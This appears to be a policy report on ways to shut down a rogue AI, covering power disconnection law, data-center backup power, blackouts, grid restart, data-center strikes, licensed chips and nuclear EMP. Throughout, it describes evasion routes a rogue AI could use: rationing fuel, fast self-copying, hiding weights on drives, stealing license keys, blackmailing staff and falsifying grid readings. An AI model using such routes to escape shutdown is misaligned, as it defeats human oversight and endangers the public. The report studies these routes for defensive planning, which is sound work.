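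The paper covers only US authority over sites where American models run, and only systems that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. If an AI can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order, Colgan and colleagues think cutting the power is unlikely to work. Their findings therefore apply mainly to the time before an AI becomes entrenched. Once it was running in dozens of countries, American law would be a minor obstacle. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, points out in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help* that AI can also run on computers outside US jurisdiction. A fast, lawful way to cut power would be most useful before an AI becomes entrenched, because stopping it then would prevent entrenchment, but the United States doesn't have one for that period.

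### Who may order a disconnection

In the United States, federal regulators oversee interstate wholesale sales of electricity, while states regulate retail sales to final customers such as data centers (Bloomberg Government, *PJM Tackling Data Center Demand Requires Federal, State Juggling*). A federal official who wanted to disconnect a data center would therefore need an emergency power.

The best known is Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Secretary of Energy order temporary connections and the generation or delivery of electricity. It doesn't mention disconnecting a customer, and the Energy Department has recently used it to keep power stations open. *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes an order of May 2025 that halted the retirement of the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan. In their *Motion to Intervene and Request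 for Rehearing and Stay* (2026), the Environmental Defense Fund, Florida Rising and the Sierra Club challenged a similar order for a coal unit in Florida.

A closer precedent came in July 2026, when the US Energy Department told East Coast data centers to use their backup generators during a heatwave. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that the purpose was to leave more grid power for residents' air conditioning. The data centers were meant to keep computing while off the grid, so the same instruction would not help against an AI.

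In 2015, Congress also gave the Secretary of Energy the power to order measures to protect or restore the grid's reliability once the president declares a "grid security emergency", such as a cyberattack on the grid. An AI attack on power stations might trigger this power, but an attack on hospitals from a rented server probably would not, because the grid would be working normally.

Texas has gone furthest in giving grid operators control over large users. Its Senate Bill 6, passed in June 2025, applies to customers that draw 75 megawatts or more, enough for tens of thousands of homes. Those that connect after the end of 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them remotely when a power shortage forces it to cut off customers. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, can also order some large users to reduce their demand or switch to backup generators as a shortage approaches.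 These switches are useful, but the law provides for their use only in response to power shortages, regardless of what a customer's computers are doing.

Utilities can usually disconnect a customer without notice if there is a dangerous condition on the premises. Regulators wrote those rules for hazards like faulty wiring. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), a report on the white paper, notes that they were not written for a computing facility whose activity endangers people thousands of miles away. A court could eventually order the disconnection, and Colgan and colleagues see this as the realistic route if companies refuse to act. But a model can leave over a fast data-center link within minutes, and a court is unlikely to rule that quickly.

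A president might order the cut first and defend it in court afterwards. That would probably work if the utility obeyed, but its lawyers would have to consider who pays the data center's customers if the order were unlawful. Other countries may have fewer difficulties. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, for example, lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, and a rogue AI could well qualify. Colgan and colleagues criticize current American proposals, including kill-switch bills, for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

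### Batteries, diesel and gas

Operators build data centers to survive a loss of grid power. Batteries take over within milliseconds and can typically carry the full load for five to fifteen minutes. Diesel generators start in the first 10 to 15 seconds, usually take over within about a minute, and run for as long as they have fuel. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site for its higher grades, and many operators store enough for one to three days. After that they rely on deliveries, often under contracts that give them priority in an emergency.

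Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Two disturbances in Northern Virginia fit that description. On 10 July 2024, equipment failed on a high-voltage line, causing a series of short voltage drops. According to NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, about 60 data centers switched to backup power, which removed 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Many had controls that, after three drops within a minute, kept the site on backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. Reconnecting them all took hours.

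The second event, on 22 July 2026, was larger. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) puts the loss at 3.8 gigawatts, up from a little over 3 gigawatts in early reports. It was the largest loss of its kind in the history of PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and other mid-Atlantic states. The local utility, Dominion Energy, told reporters that it had not disconnected anyone. It said in a statement, reproduced in The Energy News Beat's *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning*, that the data centers' own controls had moved them to backup power very briefly. The two events show that backup power takes over automatically at dozens of sites at once, but neither tested how long the fuel would last.

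Fuel deliveries are the weak point of a large site running on backup generators. A diesel generator at full output burns roughly 270 litres an hour for each megawatt, so a 100-megawatt data center would need about 650,000 litres a day, or more than 20 road tankers. A one-gigawatt campus would need over 200 tankers a day, and police could easily stop them at the gate. Some sites built for training AI also have less backup power than ordinary data centers, because an interrupted training run can resume from its last saved state.

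However, the stated hours of supply apply only if the whole building stays on. A rogue AI that controlled the site's systems could shut down most of the servers and keep a few racks for itself. At a twentieth of the normal load, two days of fuel would last about 40 days, or somewhat less because generators and cooling become less efficient. To cut the power sooner, someone would have to enter the building and turn off the generators and batteries. Many computer rooms have an emergency switch that does this to protect firefighters, and people who can reach it have little need for the utility to cut the supply.

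Cutting a data center off from the grid is even less effective if it generates its own power from gas on site. Because new grid connections are slow to obtain, developers are building power plants next to their data centers. Mondaq's *From Rejection to National Rulemaking* describes such "behind-the-meter" plants, which supply the facility without using a utility's grid. Steptoe & Johnson's *FERC's PJM Co-Location Order* reports that in December 2025 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the grid operator PJM to write clear rules for a related arrangement, in which generators serve large users on the same site.

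A site with its own gas plant may keep running after the utility opens a breaker. Its fuel arrives by pipeline and doesn't run out after two days, so the authorities would have to close a gas valve, which belongs to a different company under different rules. Closing that one valve would still cut off the supply, and most sites store little gas. In a regional blackout, the gas supply might fail anyway, because some of the equipment that produces and moves gas runs on grid electricity.

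These plants can also be unreliable. In *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, more than three dozen power experts told Malik how AI's rapid swings in demand affect generating equipment. Cranks had broken off small gas engines, and one source reported cracks in the turbines at Colossus, the Memphis computing facility of Elon Musk's company xAI. The swings are worst during training, when all the processors work in unison, so an AI that was only running copies of itself might wear out its power plant more slowly. It would still need people for repairs and spare parts.

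### A region

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that very strong AI systems run across multiple computers, so unplugging one computer would not stop them. If investigators know which data centers the AI uses, they can still cut the power to each one. Large data centers often have their own substations, so nearby homes can stay connected. A regional blackout makes sense only if the AI is somewhere in the region but nobody knows where, or if it has spread to offices and homes.

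Even the targeted version could cause an accidental blackout if done too suddenly. Supply and demand on a grid must match from second to second, and losing a large load pushes up frequency and voltage. The Virginia disturbance in July 2026 affected voltages as far away as Chicago, Boston and Miami, according to The Energy News Beat, although operators stabilised the grid within minutes. Disconnecting every data center in Northern Virginia at once would be a larger shock. Operators would have to disconnect them in stages while reducing generation, which would warn an AI that was watching.

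Utilities can deliberately black out whole regions. In late October 2019, the California utility PG&E cut power to well over two million people to prevent its lines from starting wildfires. It could choose which lines to switch off, and it warned customers beforehand.

Texas had a less controlled blackout in February 2021, when extreme cold disabled power stations and the grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut up to 20 gigawatts of demand. The utilities had intended to rotate the cuts among neighbourhoods, but they had to keep power on for circuits that ordinary homes shared with hospitals and other protected customers. That left too few circuits to rotate, and many households had no electricity for days. Utilities also cut off some gas facilities that supplied the power stations, which made the shortage worse. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, most from hypothermia. Any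 plan to black out a region but spare its essential services would face the same problem with shared circuits, and would need an accurate list of those services in advance.

### A whole country

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, leaving nearly 60 million people without electricity. In five seconds, Spain lost about 15 gigawatts of generation, around 60% of its demand at the time. Investigators for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced the collapse to excessive voltage, which caused power stations to disconnect and so raised the voltage further. Although no attacker was involved, the blackout is the best recent evidence of what a national power cut does in its first day.

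Trains stopped, and rescuers had to help some 35,000 passengers. Traffic lights and card payments failed, while hospitals ran on generators and postponed routine operations. Mobile networks worked at first, but the batteries at many masts lasted only a few hours. Cloudflare found that internet traffic over the next five hours was about 80% below the previous week's level in Spain and about 90% below it in Portugal. News reports linked at least eight deaths to the blackout, including those of three family members poisoned by generator fumes and a woman caught in a fire started by a candle. The main Spanish employers' association estimated the economic loss at €1.6 billion, while analysts at the Canadian bank RBC suggested between €2.25 billion and €4.5 billion.

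Portugal's transmission grid was running again just before 12:30 a.m. and Spain's at about 4 a.m., less than 16 hours after the collapse. Data-center operators in both countries reported that their sites ran on backup power throughout. A deliberate blackout of that length would therefore cut off the public's electricity, telephones and most internet access while leaving the most powerful computers running.

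The Iberian blackout would have stopped copies of an AI on office machines and home computers, and those on laptops a few hours later. A swarm of small agents might have lost most of its hosts. Copies in data centers would also have lost contact with most consumer devices, since so many local networks had no power. But to stop a capable system that needs data-center hardware, a blackout would have to outlast the diesel for the backup generators. That would take at least several days, and much longer if fuel deliveries continued or the AI rationed its supply. A national power cut of that length would be a far worse disaster than the Iberian one, and a blackout lasting months could kill far more people.

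### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start. Pumps, fans and control systems must run before the station generates anything, and many generators need a current to magnetise their rotating parts. After a total collapse, operators therefore begin with a few "black-start" stations, usually hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own batteries or diesel engines. They use one of these to energise a line to a larger station and start that. They then connect customers in small blocks so that demand keeps pace with supply. If they connect too much at once, the restored section collapses and they have to start it again. This process creates separate islands of working grid, and operators must match the islands' voltage and frequency before joining them.

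Operators can restore power faster if a neighbouring grid is still working. Spain was receiving power from France again 11 minutes after the blackout began, and from Morocco 20 minutes after that, while its own hydroelectric plants started separately. Portugal had to restart without outside power. According to ENTSO-E, its two black-start stations succeeded only after earlier attempts had failed, and the first station to succeed did so more than three and a half hours into the blackout. If governments had cut off a whole continent, every country would have to start alone as Portugal did, but without a working neighbour to connect to later. Nuclear power stations would not help at first, since they need outside electricity to cool their fuel safely and take days to return to service.

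Staff in the control room, power stations and substations have to act in the right order, so they need to be able to talk to each other. Grid companies have their own telephone lines, fibre and radio for this, but in a blackout the equipment runs on batteries, which may last only hours at some substations. In 2017 American regulators and NERC published a joint review of how a group of grid companies would restart without their computerised monitoring and control systems. The companies expected to manage it, but more slowly, by sending staff to substations to read instruments and operate switches, and relying heavily on voice communication to direct them. Shutting down the internet as well as the power would put that communication at risk, unless the government had made sure beforehand that the companies' own channels didn't depend on commercial networks.

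The Iberian grid's equipment was also undamaged, and nobody was trying to prevent the restart. A nuclear electromagnetic pulse might damage equipment, and a rogue AI could prevent a restart by sending false readings to control rooms or by disconnecting lines as fast as people energised them. Every data center that regained power might restart a copy of the AI, so it would be sensible to reconnect data centers last, though banks, telephone companies and the grid operators themselves rely on some of them. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until people have verified that the threat is gone, possibly with special versions for data centers.

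### Shutoffs that software cannot bypass

Utilities open most large breakers remotely, by computer. An AI that had broken into those computers could block the command to open a breaker, falsely report that it had opened, or close it again. The AI might not need to break in if utilities had already built it into their systems. *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), warns that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks.

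Gruetzemacher addresses this danger with a rule that every large power system should keep a physical shutdown that can't be hacked, such as a mechanical lever that opens a breaker with no digital device in between. The reasoning is that defenders don't have to outwit the AI if it could stop them only by physical means. He adds that restarting should require two people to prove their identity physically.

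A cyberattack in Ukraine suggests that workers could cut off electricity by hand even if utilities lost control of their computers. In December 2015 hackers took over the operators' computers at three electricity distributors, opened breakers at dozens of substations and cut off about 225,000 customers. They also sabotaged the devices that relayed remote commands, so the companies could no longer control the substations from their offices. Crews drove out and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within hours. Crews who can close a breaker by hand can generally open it by hand too. However, a more automated utility might lack the staff and manual equipment that Ukraine's distributors still had.

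Gruetzemacher presents the rule as an example for experts to refine. It covers large-scale energy systems, so it might exclude diesel generators, home solar panels with batteries and many of the new gas plants beside data centers. Regulators could extend it to any generator that supplies a data center, which would help far more against an AI than adding another switch to the public grid.

The switch could also be misused. The two-person requirement applies to restarting, but a mistaken or malicious shutdown of a national grid would itself be a catastrophe, and an AI that could not operate the switch might persuade someone to do it. Gruetzemacher wants the highest level of political authorisation for a shutdown on that scale. A substation worker who receives the order by telephone would need some way to tell that it was genuine, because the AI could imitate voices.

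## Destroying or disabling data centers

Destroying a data center's servers stops it from computing, but cutting its grid connection may not, because it can switch to backup power. Most proposals to attack data centers aim to stop people from building a dangerous AI. Attacking them after a hostile AI has spread would involve far more targets, and missing a few would matter much more.

### Strikes to prevent a dangerous AI

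The best-known proposal appeared in *Time* magazine in March 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the computations that produce a new model. Governments would shut down the large clusters of AI chips, cap the computing power anyone could use for training and track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. By "rogue" he meant a facility that broke the ban, whether or not a rogue AI was running in it.

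In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, expect governments to make similar threats without any treaty. If one country came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would fear both that it would succeed and that it would lose control of the system, so they would sabotage the project. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, and could escalate to open cyberattacks on a data center's power or cooling, then to physical attacks. The paper also recommends building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

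Both proposals rely on there being few targets, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working closely together. A strike succeeds if it delays the project by a year. The threat alone might be enough, since a government can decide not to build. But an AI that is already running in many places needs much less hardware at each one, and a delay helps only if people use the time to remove the surviving copies.

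Some of the preparation would still be useful, such as lists of sites and agreed channels between governments. A rogue AI that wanted to train a stronger successor would also need a large cluster, so strikes on the biggest sites could prevent that even if they did not stop the AI itself. To stop an AI that had already spread, however, four things would have to be true:

- People know where the sites are.
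- Those sites hold most of the computing power the AI needs.
- The attackers can reach them.
- The computing power that survives is too little for the AI to carry on.

### Where the computing power is

The largest sites are easy to find. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks them in a public database using satellite images, permits and other open records (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). Three American sites lead the November 2026 list in its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, xAI's Colossus 2 has 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August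 2024.

Smaller sites are harder to track. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, outside databases and social media posts among its leads, so researchers could easily miss a facility that nobody has publicized, even one large enough to run a leading model.

In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Germany, Japan and France had very small shares. These percentages are a rough guide, because they are more than a year old and come from a database that covered only a fraction of the world's clusters. Epoch AI also calculates from chip purchases that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

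Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centers of all kinds in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Most of them probably contain few AI chips or none. The report also estimates the world's AI computing power at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on the speed of an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022. At roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the three largest sites would hold about 2.8 million, or a sixth of that total. Newer chips do more per kilowatt, so the sites may hold more, but the world total has also grown since the report.

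Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the developer with the best public figures, had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or a tenth of the world's total AI computing power, and concludes that most of the total probably does not go to frontier AI. Destroying every data center where the leading companies train and run their models could therefore leave most of the world's AI chips intact, and a rogue AI might rent or hack into them.

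Vermeer judges that strikes would be hard to scale worldwide. He gives no figures, but a rough calculation supports him. At one kilowatt each, 17.1 million H100-equivalents draw about 17 gigawatts. That would mean about 170 sites if the average site drew 100 megawatts, or about 850 if it drew 20 megawatts. A large air force could destroy that many buildings, and in his discussion of nuclear pulses Vermeer treats all of one nation's data centers as a relatively small set of targets. But these sites are in many countries, and attackers would have to hit nearly all of them before the AI could copy itself elsewhere, which might take only minutes.

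### The hardware one copy needs

A model can run at normal speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that run it. A model with 1.05 trillion weights, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, takes up about 1.05 terabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, has 1.13 terabytes. One server can therefore hold one copy of the model, with about 78 gigabytes left over for the text it is working on.

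That server takes up part of one equipment rack and draws around 10 kilowatts at full load, about as much as a home electric car charger. A university laboratory or a medium-sized company could run one. Storing each parameter in 4 bits would halve the memory needed, with some loss of quality, so four of the chips would be enough.

Destroying a large share of the world's AI hardware would consequently leave room for a surprising number of copies:

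| Share of AI computing power destroyed | H100-equivalents left | Eight-chip servers this would make up |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 8.6 million | 1.1 million |
| **90%** | 1.7 million | 214,000 |
| **99%** | 171,000 | 21,000 |
| **99.9%** | 17,100 | 2,100 |

The last column is an upper limit because H100-equivalents measure speed, not memory, and many older servers have too little memory to hold this model without a second machine. The AI would also have to get control of the surviving servers while their owners tried to keep it out. Even so, no realistic bombing campaign would destroy 99.9% of the world's AI chips, and one server could keep a copy running. The weights of an inactive copy could be stored on a single portable drive.

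A rogue AI confined to ten servers could do only a thousandth of the work it could do with ten thousand. It could still write malicious software or deceive an official, but it could not attack hundreds of organizations at once while watching everyone who was looking for it. It would also have great difficulty improving itself, because a training run that occupies 100,000 chips for three months would take a single eight-chip server more than 3,000 years.

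Strikes on data centers could partly contain the AI, at least for as long as it could not get more chips. That might be a long time, because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all leading AI chips, according to Stanford HAI. But how dangerous ten or a thousand surviving copies would be depends on how capable each one is and whether people can find them before they spread again.

### Attacks on data centers in 2026

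Recent wars in the Middle East and Ukraine provide evidence of what happens when drones hit commercial data centers. In early March 2026, Iran retaliated for American and Israeli attacks with drones that struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. AWS immediately warned that recovery would be prolonged, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports outages in banking and payments.

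The drones damaged the buildings and their power supply, and in some places the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Each AWS region has several availability zones so that customers can keep operating if one fails. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed and the whole region went offline. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes the company's admission in September that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three Emirati zones. Most customers had moved elsewhere by then. AWS had begun advising them to leave Bahrain after the first strike, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

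Ukraine's attacks on the Russian technology company Yandex in October were more systematic. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports that drones hit three of the company's six data centers, halting those in Sasovo and Vladimir and disabling several modules in Kaluga. The first strike came on 8 October and the third on 11 October. The Kaluga site was Yandex's largest, with a maximum grid supply of 49 megawatts, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*. That is about a twentieth of the capacity at New Carlisle. Ukraine evidently located the sites even though Yandex had blurred them on its own online maps.

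The strikes also hit sites used to develop AI. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* reports that two of Yandex's three supercomputers are in Sasovo and the third is in Vladimir. Yandex used these machines to train its models, and on 12 October nobody outside the company knew their condition.

People lost many services unrelated to AI. Some users of Yandex's payment service could not access their money, and one complained of having none for food. Customers in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis. Glucose monitoring services for people with diabetes also had problems. Cybersecurity experts cited by Meduza said Russian bot traffic had fallen to 49% of its usual level. If they were right, the loss of a few large sites can halve automated activity within days, although ordinary bots do not plan to move elsewhere, as a rogue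 AI might.

Yandex had restored its main services by the end of October. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reports the company's account that engineers opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months. Replacing the damaged equipment was slower. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) cites one industry source's estimate that deliveries could take up to six months. Yandex permanently lost 2.84% of its cloud customers' data. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the affected customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data.

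This pattern suggests that a rogue AI would be hard to destroy in the same way. In both wars, the data lost for good had been kept in only one place, and a rogue AI that expected an attack would keep copies in several. Yandex's quick recovery also shows how much a distributed system can do with its surviving sites, though Yandex had thousands of staff to rebuild racks and install equipment. An AI would need people or robots to do this work.

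Ukraine hit about five Russian data centers in October, including sites belonging to the bank Sber and the internet company VK. VK said its services kept working normally. Ukraine was trying to do much less than a campaign against a rogue AI would require. No one has attempted to disable all of a country's data centers at once.

Governments and companies are making data centers harder to destroy. The United Arab Emirates is considering dispersed and underground buildings for a major AI project, and The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* reports that Ukraine is moving digital infrastructure underground. Some Russian companies have begun moving their computing abroad. Vedomosti reports that in November Vladimir Putin ordered commercial data-center operators to hold 10% of their capacity in reserve for approved services. These measures protect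 people against drones, but they would also make strikes less effective against an AI using the same buildings.

### Sites at home and abroad

A government that bombs a data center in another country without its consent commits an act of war. The UN Charter forbids using force against another state unless the Security Council authorizes it or the attacker is defending itself against an armed attack. The attacking government might argue that the host country was unwilling or unable to stop the threat, as the United States argued when it attacked the Islamic State group in Syria in 2014. Many governments reject that argument, and nobody has applied it to software. China would probably see an American strike on its data centers as the start of a war, and might retaliate with nuclear weapons.

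A strike would also destroy the evidence investigators need to tell whether the AI had been running in the building. The attacker would then find it hard to prove that the attack had been necessary.

Staff can disable a data center without explosives if the government controls the territory or the host country agrees. They can turn off the servers, unplug the network cables and take out the drives. Turning off the cooling would make densely packed AI servers overheat and shut down within minutes, usually without destroying them. Hospitals and banks could use their machines again once someone had checked them. If the American share of computing power is anywhere near three-quarters, the United States could disable most of the world's AI hardware this way without attacking anyone.

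Because ownership is concentrated, an order to five American companies might reach up to 71% of the world's AI chips, including those in their foreign data centers, although the governments there could object. Such an order would work much faster than negotiating with every host country. But the companies would have to obey, and their staff would need physical access to the data centers in case the AI had taken over the control systems. Chips in China, on private premises and at smaller cloud companies would keep running.

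### Chips that stop without authorization

A chip could also shut itself down unless it regularly received permission to continue. Authorities could then stop issuing permissions, and the chips would shut down when their last ones ran out. No one would have to find a rogue AI's hardware or travel to it. Gruetzemacher's idea that robots should need periodic renewal follows the same principle.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie describes a chip that needs repeated licenses to keep working. The chip generates a random number, which its operator sends to a licensing authority. The authority signs the number with a secret cryptographic key and returns it as a license. A circuit on the chip checks the signature against a matching public key and allows a limited amount of further use. Each license requires a new random number, so nobody can reuse an old license. Petrie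 proposes putting thousands of these circuits on each chip so that an attacker with physical access could not bypass the check by disabling just one.

The length of each license would be a compromise. If licenses lasted a month, a rogue AI could keep running for up to a month after the authority refused to renew, but if they lasted an hour, a fault at the authority could stop much of the world's computing within hours. The authority could refuse selectively only if it knew which chips the AI was using. Otherwise it would have to stop every chip, including those used by hospitals and by the people fighting the AI.

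The secret key would also be an obvious target. An AI that stole it could license its own chips indefinitely. An AI could also get licenses by persuading or blackmailing the authority's staff. A hostile government could use its control of the licenses to shut down another country's economy. Dividing the key among several countries would make both kinds of abuse harder, but any country whose part was essential could then block renewals.

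The technology is still at the design stage. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, found that AI chips already had many of the necessary features, such as checks on their startup software, but that these would need better protection against tampering. No major manufacturer is known to sell AI chips that require such a license to run. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location, a much weaker control than a license requirement.

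Nvidia, which supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing power, opposes built-in off switches. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that they would create a permanent weakness for hackers and hostile governments to exploit. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in a chip it sold there. Off switches would give Chinese buyers a strong reason to prefer chips from Huawei, whose market share is small but growing.

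Chips already in use would lack the new licensing circuits, and replacing them would take years. World AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that growth continued, chips sold in the first two years of a licensing rule would provide about 90% of the total. Older chips would keep running without permission until they wore out, and there are already enough of them to fill about two million eight-chip servers.

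## Using nuclear electromagnetic pulses

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) could damage computers that nobody has located, including those with older chips that have no off switch. The nuclear explosion releases a burst of energy, similar to a very strong radio signal, that can damage electronics and disrupt power lines across an area as large as a country, but no blast or radioactivity reaches the ground. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), Vermeer said that people "throw out these wild options" without considering whether they would work or would cause as many problems as they solved.

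Vermeer treats a HEMP as an absolute last resort. He argues that it could be a workable measure only if four things were true:

- The pulse would damage or disrupt enough of the electronics on the ground.
- The United States would have enough suitable weapons and missiles.
- The attack would hurt the AI's ability to reach its goals more than it hurt people's efforts to survive.
- Other nuclear powers would probably not respond with a massive nuclear attack.

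He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four hold, especially if the attack has to cover the whole world.

### The three parts of the pulse

Engineers divide the pulse into E1, E2 and E3, in order of arrival. Vermeer's main technical source is *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP)*, a 2010 report by Savage, Gilbert and Radasky for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It explains that E1 begins when gamma rays from the explosion strike air molecules, mostly 20 to 40 kilometers above the ground, and knock electrons loose. The Earth's magnetic field turns these electrons in the same direction at the same time, so together they act like the current in a huge transmitting antenna.

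E1 is over within about a millionth of a second. In the standard version engineers use for testing, it peaks at 50,000 volts per meter after about five billionths of a second. It carries little energy, about a tenth of a joule per square meter, which is what a 10-kilowatt FM radio station delivers from a mile away in three minutes. E1 is dangerous because the energy arrives all at once. It mainly threatens electronics and power-line insulators.

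The E2 pulse follows E1 and is much weaker. Horton (2019), in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, estimates its strength at about 100 volts per meter, compares it to a nearby lightning strike, and expects no damage to the high-voltage grid. Power companies already protect their equipment against lightning, though E1 might have destroyed some of that protection a moment earlier.

E3 lasts from seconds to minutes. The explosion distorts the Earth's magnetic field, as a severe solar storm does, and produces a field of only tens of volts per kilometer. At 20 volts per kilometer, a conductor one centimeter long would pick up 0.2 millivolts, too little to affect a computer. A power line 100 kilometers long would pick up 2,000 volts and carry a nearly steady current into the transformers at its ends. Transformers work on alternating current, and a steady current magnetizes their iron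 cores too strongly, so they heat up and draw extra power. If enough of them do this at once, the grid's voltage collapses. A solar storm blacked out Quebec this way in 1989, for 12 hours according to MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government.

Vermeer bases his analysis on E1 alone because it is the part of the pulse that damages electronics directly. He treats E3 mainly as collateral damage, but suggests that later work could consider using it to cut off the AI's electricity.

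### Whether the pulse would disable computers

A field of 50,000 volts per meter induces about 500 volts in a conductor one centimeter long. Computer chips run on a few volts or less, so 500 volts could permanently damage small components connected to that conductor. Buildings weaken the field before it reaches the chips. Every 20 decibels of shielding reduces the field tenfold. A windowless building with metal siding provides about 20 decibels, which leaves 5,000 volts per meter inside, or 50 volts per centimeter. Masonry and concrete provide less shielding, but Vermeer still considers it significant.

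These figures apply where the pulse is strongest. In an example that Savage and colleagues worked out in detail, the field averaged only about 10% of its maximum over the whole area that the pulse reached. Combining the two reductions gives a wide range for the same one-centimeter conductor:

| | No shielding | Metal building (20 decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the pulse is strongest** | 500 volts | 50 volts |
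| **At the average field strength** | about 52 volts | about 5 volts |

A server in a metal building a few hundred kilometers from where the pulse is strongest might therefore be exposed to a field of about 5 volts per centimeter. That could still crash it, but many electronic devices have protection against static electricity, which can reach thousands of volts.

Cables make the outcome harder to predict. Longer wires generally collect more energy, but beyond a few meters the voltage can't be estimated by multiplying field strength by length, because the pulse is too brief to act on the whole wire at once. Savage and colleagues calculated that a 100-meter overhead wire could carry a current of hundreds of amperes. The weak points of a data center are therefore likely to be its power supply and any metal cables coming in from outside. Operators can put surge protectors on both. They also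 send most of their data over optical fiber, which carries no current unless the cable contains metal.

Savage and colleagues distinguish the permanent damage a pulse can cause from "upset", in which a system makes errors or stops until someone restarts it. Running machines are more vulnerable than machines that are off, because the pulse can open a path through which a machine's own power supply burns out its circuits. An AI would usually be running when the pulse arrived, which favors the attackers. But a server that only needed a restart could be running its copy of the AI again within minutes.

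The pulse would be almost useless for eradicating the AI. Savage and colleagues note that a wristwatch is much too small for a HEMP to affect. The same reasoning suggests that an unplugged portable drive holding a copy of the AI's weights would survive. Laptops and phones running on batteries would also have a good chance of surviving. The attack might disable much of the hardware a large model needs but still leave copies of the model in many places.

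Nobody can know how much damage a nuclear pulse would do to modern equipment without setting one off over it. Laboratories can fire artificial pulses at single devices, but not at a whole city of connected ones. Vermeer sees no practical way to resolve this uncertainty, and he thinks the materials and design of large computing facilities, the most likely targets, may shield them especially well.

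### How many detonations it would take

A pulse reaches every point on the ground with a direct line of sight to the explosion. In the example from Savage and colleagues, that was almost 3 million square kilometers, more than a third of the contiguous United States, but most of that area received a weak field. Vermeer estimates that a single detonation would produce more than 75% of the peak field over only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Iceland. A higher detonation would reach a larger area but weaken the field on the ground.

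The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometers. If each detonation covers 100,000 square kilometers at high strength, covering the whole area would take about 80 detonations. Vermeer gives a range of 50 to 100. For the world, he assumes, as an extreme example, that attackers would need to cover a tenth of the land. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land, so covering a tenth would take about 150 detonations, and covering all of it would take about 1,500.

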